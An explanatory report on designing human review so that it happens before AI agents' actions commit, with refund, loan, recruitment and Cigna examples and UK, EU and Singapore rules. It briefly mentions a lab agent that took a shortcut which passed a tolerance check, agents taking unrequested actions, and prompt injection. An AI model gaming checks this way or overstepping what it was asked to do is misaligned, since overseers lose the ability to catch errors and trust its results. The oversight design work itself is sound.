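# Human review before AI agents' actions take effect: how to design workflows in which the reviewer can still change the outcome

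## What does it mean for review to come before the consequences?

Human review of an AI system means that a person checks what the system proposes or has already done, and has some power to change it. Engineers and regulators often call this a "human in the loop". It is a common safeguard for AI agents, which pursue goals by using software tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages and making payments. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control because the agent would ask permission before any action of consequence. Passi and Singh (2026) quote that promise and doubt it in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society.

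With a chatbot, the timing of a check hardly matters, because a reader who spots a wrong answer can ignore it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with agents, whose tools can turn the same mistake into an irreversible change. A reviewer who checks after such a change may still find the mistake but can't undo it.

A company might ask an agent to find customers who were overcharged, refund them and write to them. The agent works through the billing records and proposes 240 refunds totalling $18,600, which a finance manager has to approve. Whether she can still change the outcome depends on when in the agent's work she reviews them.

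### The agent loop

An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as "run this command and report the output". If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Control returns to the user only when the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool request. The agent can make hundreds of tool calls before then.

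An agent's closing message is often the least important thing it produces. Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. A user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. The edit is already on disk when the user reads the report.

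The model can only request actions, which the surrounding program carries out. The basic loop doesn't include human review, but it can be added between these two steps. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can attach a "hook", code that runs before the tool does and can reject the call. If the hook rejects it, the tool never runs and the model receives the rejection as its result. The kit can also send the request to a person for approval at this point, which creates an approval gate, a place in a workflow where software holds an action until a reviewer allows it. According to the documentation, Claude typically responds to a refusal by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed, so a reviewer who refuses one call may soon face another.

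Review can also happen at other points. Passi and Singh list four: before the user delegates the task, at the plan, during execution, and at the output. In the refund task, the manager could cap the size of any refund before the agent starts, check the list of 240, approve the refund calls as they come up, or read the summary at the end. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common patterns. The agent may pause for approval before each consequential action, act first and then show its results, or run alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask.

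### The commit point

An action's commit point is the moment after which nobody can fully prevent its consequences. The idea has a precursor in database engineering. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* covers business processes that run across several services, such as an order that involves stock, payment and delivery. The designer breaks the process into steps and gives the early ones compensating transactions, which offset them if a later step fails. After a step called the "pivot transaction", the process can't be reversed and the remaining steps have to run to completion. Microsoft warns that compensation may also fail and leave the records inconsistent.

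Where the commit point falls depends on the kind of action:

- **Fully reversible.** Somebody can put back exactly what was there before. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the example of creating a file, which deleting it undoes. Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- **Reversible only by a compensating action.** A second action offsets the first without erasing it. A traveller can cancel a booked ticket, for a fee.
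- **Irreversible.** No second action makes up for the first, or only at a prohibitive cost. Zhai and colleagues' examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

A better model does not make an irreversible action reversible. As Zhai and colleagues put it, no improvement in planning will unsend a delivered email. But a designer can change the tools, or the order of the steps, so that the irreversible ones come late.

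The classifications disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as an action that a correction can compensate for. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter classification is better for deciding when to review, because a correction changes what the recipient believes next, but she has still read the first message and may have acted on it.

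Waghmare and Sufi also set three demanding requirements for a change to be "fully reversible." The earlier state must be fully recorded. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first requirement and still fail the other two.

Even then, a reversible action can become irreversible. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method merged the two sets of changes and kept the later work, but it could not merge edits to the same line. These were small tests on synthetic files, designed to check particular claims about recovery, so they don't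 measure how often this happens. They do show that somebody else's action can create a commit point while the agent is idle.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' software and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools and labelled 21.5% of them irreversible. The first figure is a share of calls that agents made, and the second is a share of available tools. Both depend on questionable labels. Claude classified the calls for Anthropic, and when Sufi rechecked 148 of the catalogue's ratings with AI help, 75 matched and 67 came out higher. Even 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. An average over all agents also shouldn't reassure a company whose task consists of paying and writing to customers, especially since nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering.

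### The refund task, step by step

Suppose the company takes payments through Stripe, a payment processor, and writes to customers from Gmail.

| Step | Kind of action | Commit point |
|---|---|---|
| Read the billing records | Changes nothing | None |
| Draw up the list of 240 refunds | Fully reversible | None while the list stays inside the company |
| Issue the refunds | Reversible only by a compensating action | When Stripe's cancellation window closes |
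| Email the customers | Irreversible | 5 to 30 seconds after sending |

The refund step is harder to undo than it looks. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, the business has a "very short window" to cancel from its Dashboard, the web page where staff manage payments. After that, the business has to create a new charge to recover the money, and Stripe suggests sending the customer a payment link, which the customer can ignore. According to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, a page for developers, software such as the agent can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to do something, and Stripe requires staff to cancel card refunds by hand in the Dashboard.

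Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* gives a default undo window of five seconds and a maximum of thirty. After that, the message can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. An undo window can sometimes replace prior approval, but this one is too short. If all 240 emails went out together, the manager would have to check eight a second, even with the maximum window.

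Now suppose the agent issues the refunds at 10:00 and sends the emails at 10:02. At 10:20 the manager receives a form for approving or rejecting the 240 refunds, which total $18,600. She finds that 30 of the customers were never overcharged and clicks "reject", but those 30 people already have the money and an email from the company saying it is theirs. She can ask for it back, apologise, and have somebody correct the agent's instructions before the next run. These steps are worth taking, but her review is an audit, because clicking "reject" can't stop the refunds or the emails.

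A useful test for any such form is to ask what would happen to the customers if the reviewer said no. If the form had arrived at 10:01, the manager could have stopped the letters, but probably not the payments. The same review can come before one commit point and after another. Even a form that arrives before both may be too late in practice if the decision is already committed in effect, meaning that it is formally open but she can no longer change it without unacceptable consequences.

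### Before, during and after

Only review before an action can prevent all of the action's consequences. To do so, the review must be blocking, meaning that the agent cannot take the action until the reviewer has decided. Even then, the reviewer cannot catch a fault that the proposal does not show. If the agent has misread a discount code and the manager sees only names and amounts, she will approve the error along with everything else.

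Watching an agent work doesn't hold up its actions. The watcher can interrupt, but that prevents the next action, not the one that raised the alarm. A manager who notices a problem at the twelfth refund can stop the other 228 if the agent issues them slowly and one at a time, but not if it submits them as a batch. Passi and Singh put both approval pauses and watching under "real-time monitoring", but the distinction matters for prevention.

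Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the time a user has completed 750 sessions. Over the same progression, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the approach may be sensible for code on a developer's own machine, where most edits can be undone, but it would be a poor way to supervise 240 payments, which are harder to reverse.

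An audit after a run can't prevent anything in that run, but it lets people start compensating actions and change the next run, and it sometimes finds problems that no earlier check would have caught. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory test an agent on data about fruit flies. The agent had to compute each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed, and a person asked to approve the final numbers would have had no reason to refuse. The researchers found the shortcut only when they traced how the agent had reached its result.

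Such tracing is hard work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Putting the review at the right moment does not make it work. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight of agents:

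- **Knowledge:** the reviewer understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** she can direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools or forbidding a course of action.
- **Timely intervention:** she can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

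Intervention depends on the other three conditions. The researchers complain that developers tend to supply it first, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person at the prompt then takes the blame for failures she had no real means of preventing. The four conditions are a framework drawn from fieldwork and interviews, not a tested procedure, but they fit the refund case. Even if the form is moved to 9:55, before any money leaves, the manager still needs to know that the agent sometimes mistakes a price rise for an overcharge. She also needs to see the charges behind each row and be able to reject 30 rows while approving the other 210.

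### When the system only recommends

Some systems make recommendations but take no actions. For example, a credit-scoring model gives a lender a score and a recommendation to decline an applicant, and a loan officer signs off on it. The commit point comes when the lender applies the decision, usually by telling the applicant.

The timing of review matters under British data protection law. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* that a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The law firm Stevens & Bolton dates the updated draft of that guidance to 31 March 2026. According to another firm, Burges Salmon, the draft says the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, before anyone applies it to a person, and must be able to alter the outcome. The reviewer must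 also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and must take the relevant data into account. Slaughter and May add that ad hoc spot checks are not enough. The regulator's list is close to Passi and Singh's, although theirs concerns software agents rather than decisions such as loans.

An officer who signs Wednesday's loan refusals on Friday, after the letters have gone out, is auditing them. She can still reverse a refusal and offer the loan, which is a compensating action, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the flat.

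## How can a decision be settled before the reviewer sees it?

Suppose the lender moves the loan officer's signature from Friday to Tuesday, before any letters go out. In principle she can now stop a wrong refusal, but the decision may still be settled in practice. A branch manager may already have told the applicant to look elsewhere. The officer may see only a score, or have to write her supervisor a memo each time she overrules the model. A workflow can take a decision away from a reviewer in at least five ways while leaving her formal authority in place, and real workflows often combine them.

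### Earlier steps have already had effects

A reviewer who is consulted late in an agent's task can decide only on the actions that remain. *Where to Put the Human*, Pan's blog essay for engineers, describes an agent that looks up an order, calculates a refund, issues it, sends a confirmation email and updates the customer database. If the company puts the approval step at the email, the refund has already been issued, and the reviewer can decide only whether to tell the customer about it. Rejecting the email makes matters slightly worse, because the customer then has an unexplained payment.

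Pan's other example is a coding agent that has uploaded its changes to a shared code store, opened a pull request (a formal proposal to merge them) and commented on colleagues' tasks. The changes don't enter the main code until somebody approves them, but closing the pull request doesn't undo the effects of the upload, which may already have started automated tests and sent notifications. If the agent left a password in one of the files, anyone with access to the store could already have copied it.

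Pan calls review at the end of the chain "mostly theater". That is fair for the refund but too harsh for the coding agent, whose reviewer can still keep bad code out of the product.

### A score or filter has removed the alternatives

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and a program ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 20. She reads all 20 applications carefully and decides whom to interview. She decides the outcome for those 20, but the program already rejected the other 380, and nobody reviewed those rejections. More time or training wouldn't help her find the good applicants it rejected, because she isn't shown their applications.

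The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is. An employer could easily check its own filter by mixing some rejected applications, unmarked, in with the top 20 and seeing whether the recruiter picks any of them.

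A filter can also remove facts. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, describes a hypothetical system that reads students' requests for help, assigns each a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should take the case. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer. A student might write about unpaid rent and add that she has stopped going to classes. If the system files this under "accommodation" and the summary leaves out the missed classes, the member of staff will probably approve a sensible reply about rent, because they have the authority to refer the case elsewhere but see no reason to.

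### Other people have begun to rely on the result

Suppose that in the refund task, the agent saves the list of 240 refunds in a shared internal folder at 9:30. Phone support staff find it and tell twelve callers that their refunds are on the way. The finance manager receives the form at 9:55. No money has moved, but if any of those twelve customers were never overcharged, rejecting their refunds now means breaking a promise.

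Software can rely on a draft too. If the accounting system reads the folder and records $18,600 as owed to customers, and the reviewer then rejects the draft, the accounts stay wrong until somebody corrects them.

The agent did nothing between 9:30 and 9:55, so a record of its actions would not show the problem. A slow review can also become less effective, because more people act on the list the longer the manager takes to check it. The simplest precaution is to keep unapproved work out of the places where colleagues and other programs look for settled facts.

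### Saying no costs the reviewer more than saying yes

According to the University of Kent's post, a design encourages approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. The effect can be large even for a reviewer who never misses an error. Suppose she has two hours for 200 cases, and approving takes five seconds but rejecting takes ten minutes because she has to fill in a form and explain herself to a supervisor. She can reject ten cases and approve the other 190 in just under two hours, but an eleventh rejection would put her over. If 20 of the cases are wrong, it is settled before she starts that at least ten of them will go through, unless she works late or leaves cases unanswered.

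Asking reviewers why they rejected an action is still useful because their answers help somebody correct the agent. The company could let the rejection take effect at once and collect the reason afterwards, or ask for a short reason whether the reviewer approves or rejects.

Employers also have a financial motive to hurry reviewers. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable cost, while use of the AI model made up 20 to 25%. Pan concludes that banks should review fewer things and choose them by risk. A bank that instead shortens every review can save the same amount, but it gets much less value from the money it still spends on review.

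### Silence counts as consent

Some approval queues release an action when a deadline passes without an answer. If refunds go out at 17:00 unless the manager objects, her silence counts as approval even if she is ill, in a long meeting or hasn't opened the message. Unless the software distinguishes missed deadlines from explicit approvals, the log will later show 240 approved refunds even though nobody looked at them.

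A blocking review needs the opposite default, where nothing happens until the reviewer answers. But while she is away, customers who really were overcharged have to wait for their money. Having a second reviewer take over after a set time covers her absence without treating it as approval.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-documented case of a review settled in advance comes from American health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A fairly simple program compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for particular illnesses, and flagged mismatches for denial. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims went to Cigna's medical directors for signature.

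According to internal Cigna records and former employees, the company's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, so she had been sent too many claims to read the files.

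In this review, the doctors signed before Cigna refused payment, and a medical director has the authority to approve a claim. But the software had already marked the claims for denial, and the doctors saw none of the evidence against denial. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

A denial stood unless the patient appealed, and in one corporate document Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

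Cigna had effectively settled these decisions much earlier, when it chose what to put on the list. In 2014 its officials added a test for nerve damage after estimating that Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. A doctor who objected at that stage could have changed thousands of outcomes, which the doctors reviewing the queue had no time to do.

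Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said no patient lost care, because its reviews took place after treatment. That is true, but a patient whose claim is denied still has a bill. Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers.

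### What has happened in court

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not shown which terms of their plans covered the treatments. Three of the six patients also lost their other claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never handled their cases.

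The other three plaintiffs' surviving claim concerns who made the decision. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx. The judge found that reading unreasonable because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which the plan's plain language did not allow. A related claim also went forward under a California law that reserves denials based on medical necessity for competent health professionals. On that claim, the judge observed that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

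At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to pay for common, cheap tests and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. A third patient withdrew under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, which left two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The court scheduled the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

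### The rejection test

A designer can look for all five mechanisms by asking what would change if the reviewer said no now, who would have to act, and what it would cost. The answers below are for the refund task, in which the agent pays at 10:00 and sends the emails at 10:02, and 30 of the 240 refunds are wrong.

| When the form arrives | What a "no" changes | Who has to act | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
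| 9:55, and only the manager has seen the list | No money or emails go out | Whoever corrects the list | 210 customers wait longer, unless she can reject single rows |
| 9:55, but support staff have promised refunds to twelve callers | No money or emails go out | Support staff as well, who call back anyone they misinformed | The same wait, plus broken promises |
| 10:01 | The emails stop, but the payments stand | Finance staff, who try to cancel 30 refunds and then ask for the money back | About $2,325 at the average refund, less what customers return |
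| 10:20 | Nothing in this run | Finance staff, plus somebody to write 30 corrections | The same money, and 30 customers with a letter saying it is theirs |

A trial run is a better way than a diagram to find out whether a rejection stops the action. The designer submits a case that ought to fail, has a reviewer reject it and follows what happens. If the agent carries on, or the payment goes out anyway, the review step is not connected to the action. If the reviewer has to phone the payments team and persuade them to stop, the rejection is only a request. The designer should also time rejection and approval, because a tired reviewer is likely to approve if rejecting takes much longer. A second trial, in which the reviewer doesn't answer, shows whether the action goes ahead without a decision.

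Some downsides of saying no are unavoidable. Before the first hard case, the company should judge how much it will accept, for example by stating that the manager may hold any refund for two days without asking anyone. Otherwise the reviewer has to set the limit herself while colleagues wait for an answer.

A Cigna doctor could presumably have changed the outcome alone by refusing to sign a denial. The process still failed because an informed refusal required opening the file, and with 121,000 claims in two months, a doctor had time to open very few.

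A low rejection rate can't replace the test, because it may mean either that reviewers can't reject an action or that the agent is usually right. The Business Times piece suggests collecting evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems, change the proposed action, or only add delay. Passing the test shows that a reviewer could act on an error if she noticed it, but not that she would notice it.

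### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The problem of the upstream score arose in European law over consumer credit. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

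Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation can try to avoid it simply by putting a person at the end of the process and saying that she decided. In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, that person worked for a different company.

SCHUFA, a German agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its clients, such as the lender, made the decisions.

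In December 2023 the CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, ruled that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned in three steps:

- **There was a decision.** The regulation doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- **The decision was solely automated.** Nobody disputed that software produced the score.
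- **It affected her significantly.** The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court was also worried that an applicant could be left without an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency knew how the score worked but wouldn't owe her an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. The ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if an applicant doesn't invoke it. SCHUFA's scoring therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the court left the German judges to decide whether a provision of German law provided one.

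Adding a loan officer downstream therefore doesn't take a score out of Article 22 if the bank nearly always follows it. It is unsettled how much a bank must rely on a score to count as doing so "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. The ruling doesn't establish how the court would treat a bank whose officers overturn one score in five. The court also didn't have to distinguish an officer who follows the score blindly from one who checks each file and usually agrees.

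Article 22 also doesn't specify when the human intervention has to happen, so it could come as an appeal after the refusal. Nor does it specify what powers the person who intervenes must have, although a right to contest a decision means little if nobody can change it.

The GDPR's text may still change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the changes, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states no longer contains the proposal to weaken Article 22.

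### The British rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. They remove the general prohibition, and Inside Privacy reports that the ICO describes the new rules as a right of challenge with safeguards. An organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision by machine alone if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

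British law therefore provides for human involvement at two points. The test in Article 22A is whether there was meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", so that person must be involved before the outcome. The safeguards provide for a different person to review the decision afterwards if someone complains. An organisation can't use this later review to show that a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision.

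The ICO's draft guidance, the most explicit of these texts about timing and authority, calls for the reviewer to look at a decision before anyone applies it and to have the power to change it. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO also proposes a broad definition of "decision". An early sift like the recruiter's can then count as a decision in its own right, even though a person chooses among the remaining candidates.

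The draft has limits as a standard. The ICO's consultation ran until 29 May 2026, with the final version expected that summer (Hogan Lovells, 2026). In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The rules also don't require a company to review a decision before it takes effect. A company that can't afford real reviewers may do better to admit that its process is automated and provide the safeguards than to employ people who approve decisions without reviewing them.

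### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion unchecked), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

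The Act is fairly demanding about the reviewer's authority but much less so about timing. A reviewer can use the power to "reverse" an output after it has taken effect, and Article 14 does not generally require approval before action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even then, the Act allows other laws to waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

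These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that refunds overcharged customers falls into neither category, so its owner will probably have to design the review without guidance from Article 14.

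### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions. This is closer to a rule about timing than anything in Article 14, but the framework is voluntary and each organisation chooses its own checkpoints.

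The Monetary Authority of Singapore also urges banks, in its guidelines on AI risk, to apply controls in proportion to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to the Business Times. Under proportionate controls, a bank can skip approval for an agent that assembles documents but require it for a large transfer to a new recipient. A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, covers how banks can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them to a person. The bank still has to work out for itself whether the person who receives an escalated transfer can stop it.

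## Which actions should wait for a person, and at what stage of the work?

Singapore's framework leaves each organisation to choose which of an agent's actions need approval. Requiring approval for all of them rarely works, because a manager who has to approve hundreds of mostly harmless tool calls will soon stop reading them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and that sending none leaves the agent without limits. A company has to decide which actions a person should review, and then at what point in the task the reviewer can judge them best.

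### What makes an action worth holding

The first consideration is whether an action can be reversed, because a mistake that someone can fix in a minute rarely justifies waiting for a reviewer. Before OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser for a person, it ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent made 13 errors, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

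A designer also has to consider how much is at stake. Anybody can correct a wrong medication reminder in a calendar in seconds, but the patient may miss a dose before anybody notices. Designers often can't judge the stakes from a tool's name, since the same payment tool can send $8 or $80,000.

Actions that reach beyond the organisation deserve more caution than internal ones. A company can correct its own records, but it needs a customer's cooperation to recover a payment, and it can't take back a letter the customer has read. Even a routine change to who may open a document can disclose the whole document to outsiders.

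It also matters whether the user asked for the action. An action nobody requested is more likely to be wrong, and the user isn't looking out for it. Microsoft researchers built Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that can browse the web and run code, to study how people supervise such systems. Their paper, *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), warns that agents may send freedom of information requests to government agencies or buy products without approval.

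An agent may still need approval for an action that someone has requested. When a user told Operator to email a company for a password reset, it drafted the message and asked whether to send it. The user had authorised an email but hadn't seen this one. Similarly, the finance manager asked the agent to refund overcharged customers, but she hadn't necessarily agreed to these 240 refunds.

Whether an action should wait for a person can depend on the circumstances. AWS suggests considering the type of action together with signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. A company that normally refunds ten customers a day could hold a batch of 240 refunds for review solely because the number is unusual.

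### A simple rule

These criteria don't settle how much waiting a given risk justifies. A rough calculation can help. An approval gate is worth having when

p × L × c > r + d

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and c is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. On the other side, r is the cost of the review and d is the cost of the delay.

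Without a gate, the company loses p × L per action on average. The reviewer prevents only the share c of that loss, and the company pays r + d for every action reviewed, including the many that were fine.

Suppose one action in 200 is harmful (p = 0.5%) and each review costs $5 in staff time and delay.

| Unrecoverable loss (L) | Catch rate (c) | Average loss prevented | Cost of the gate | Worth gating? |
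|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.5 | $50 | $5 | Yes |
| $20,000 | 0.1 | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| $200 | 0.5 | $0.50 | $5 | No |
| $200 | 0.1 | $0.10 | $5 | No |

The gate on the $200 action would lose money even with a perfect reviewer, who would prevent only $1 of loss for each $5 spent. When more is at stake, whether a gate is worth its cost depends on the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. A reviewer who stops half of them is worth her cost once the possible loss exceeds $2,000, but one who stops a tenth is worth it only above $10,000. A company that assumes its reviewers stop half when they actually stop a tenth will lose money on every gate where the possible loss is between $2,000 and $10,000.

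The answer also depends on what counts as one action. The average refund in the running example is $77.50, and 30 of the 240 are wrong, so p is 12.5%. If customers return none of the money, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.5 prevents an average loss of about $4.84 per refund, slightly less than the $5 it costs to review each one separately. If she reviews the whole list at once, she prevents about $1,160 in losses, which justifies an hour or two of her time if she catches as many errors in a list as she would one by one.

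### What the rule leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of good actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If she rejects 1% of the harmless actions and each mistake costs $500 in lost business, that adds almost $5 per action, because 99.5% of the actions are harmless. The gate then costs nearly $10 per action, and having the weaker reviewer check the $20,000 action only breaks even.

The formula also doesn't show whether the agent should be doing the task at all. With a catch rate of 0.1, the gate on the $20,000 action prevents $10 of an expected $100 loss, leaving $90. If the action is worth less than $90 to the company, the agent shouldn't be allowed to take it, with or without a gate. For example, OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, and it refused 94% of them on a test set.

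The inputs are also uncertain and can change. Few companies know p, and an attacker can raise it by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read (prompt injection). Every new gate gives the reviewer more requests to answer, and approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many harmless requests, may lower her catch rate at all the other gates.

Expected cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive a loss. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as the $20,000 case, $100, but the larger loss might put a small company out of business. L should also include losses to customers or strangers, which a company may be tempted to leave out.

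The rule works best in clear cases, where one side is ten times the other. The case with $10 on one side and $5 on the other is too close to decide with guessed inputs.

### How two products draw the line

AWS publishes advice for companies that build agents on its services. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, it sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers:

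- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions go ahead.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead, and the software makes an operator aware of them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval.

Only the last tier holds an action until a person has reviewed it. The middle tier notifies someone but doesn't stop the action, so it suits actions whose mistakes can still be corrected. In the refund task, the agent could read billing records and draft the list on its own. Storing the draft in a restricted folder might trigger a notification, while refunds and emails would wait for review.

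AWS's security guidance is stricter. Only read-only operations can run without review, and even low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and external messages need more scrutiny, possibly from several people. The two pages differ on how to treat an agent that saves hundreds of harmless drafts. By the cost rule, the tiers are the better starting point here, since a person who approves every draft will have less attention left for the payments.

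Magentic-UI has a finer filter, called ActionGuard, which works in four steps:

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button maybe, and scrolling a page never.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the software checks the label before anything runs.
3. A "never" action runs immediately. An "always" action waits for the user to approve or reject it.
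4. For a "maybe" action, a language model with its own instructions judges whether the user needs to approve it. If not, the action runs.

The middle group exists because the same type of action, a click, can open a menu or place an order. A developer who went by action type alone would have to hold every click for review or none.

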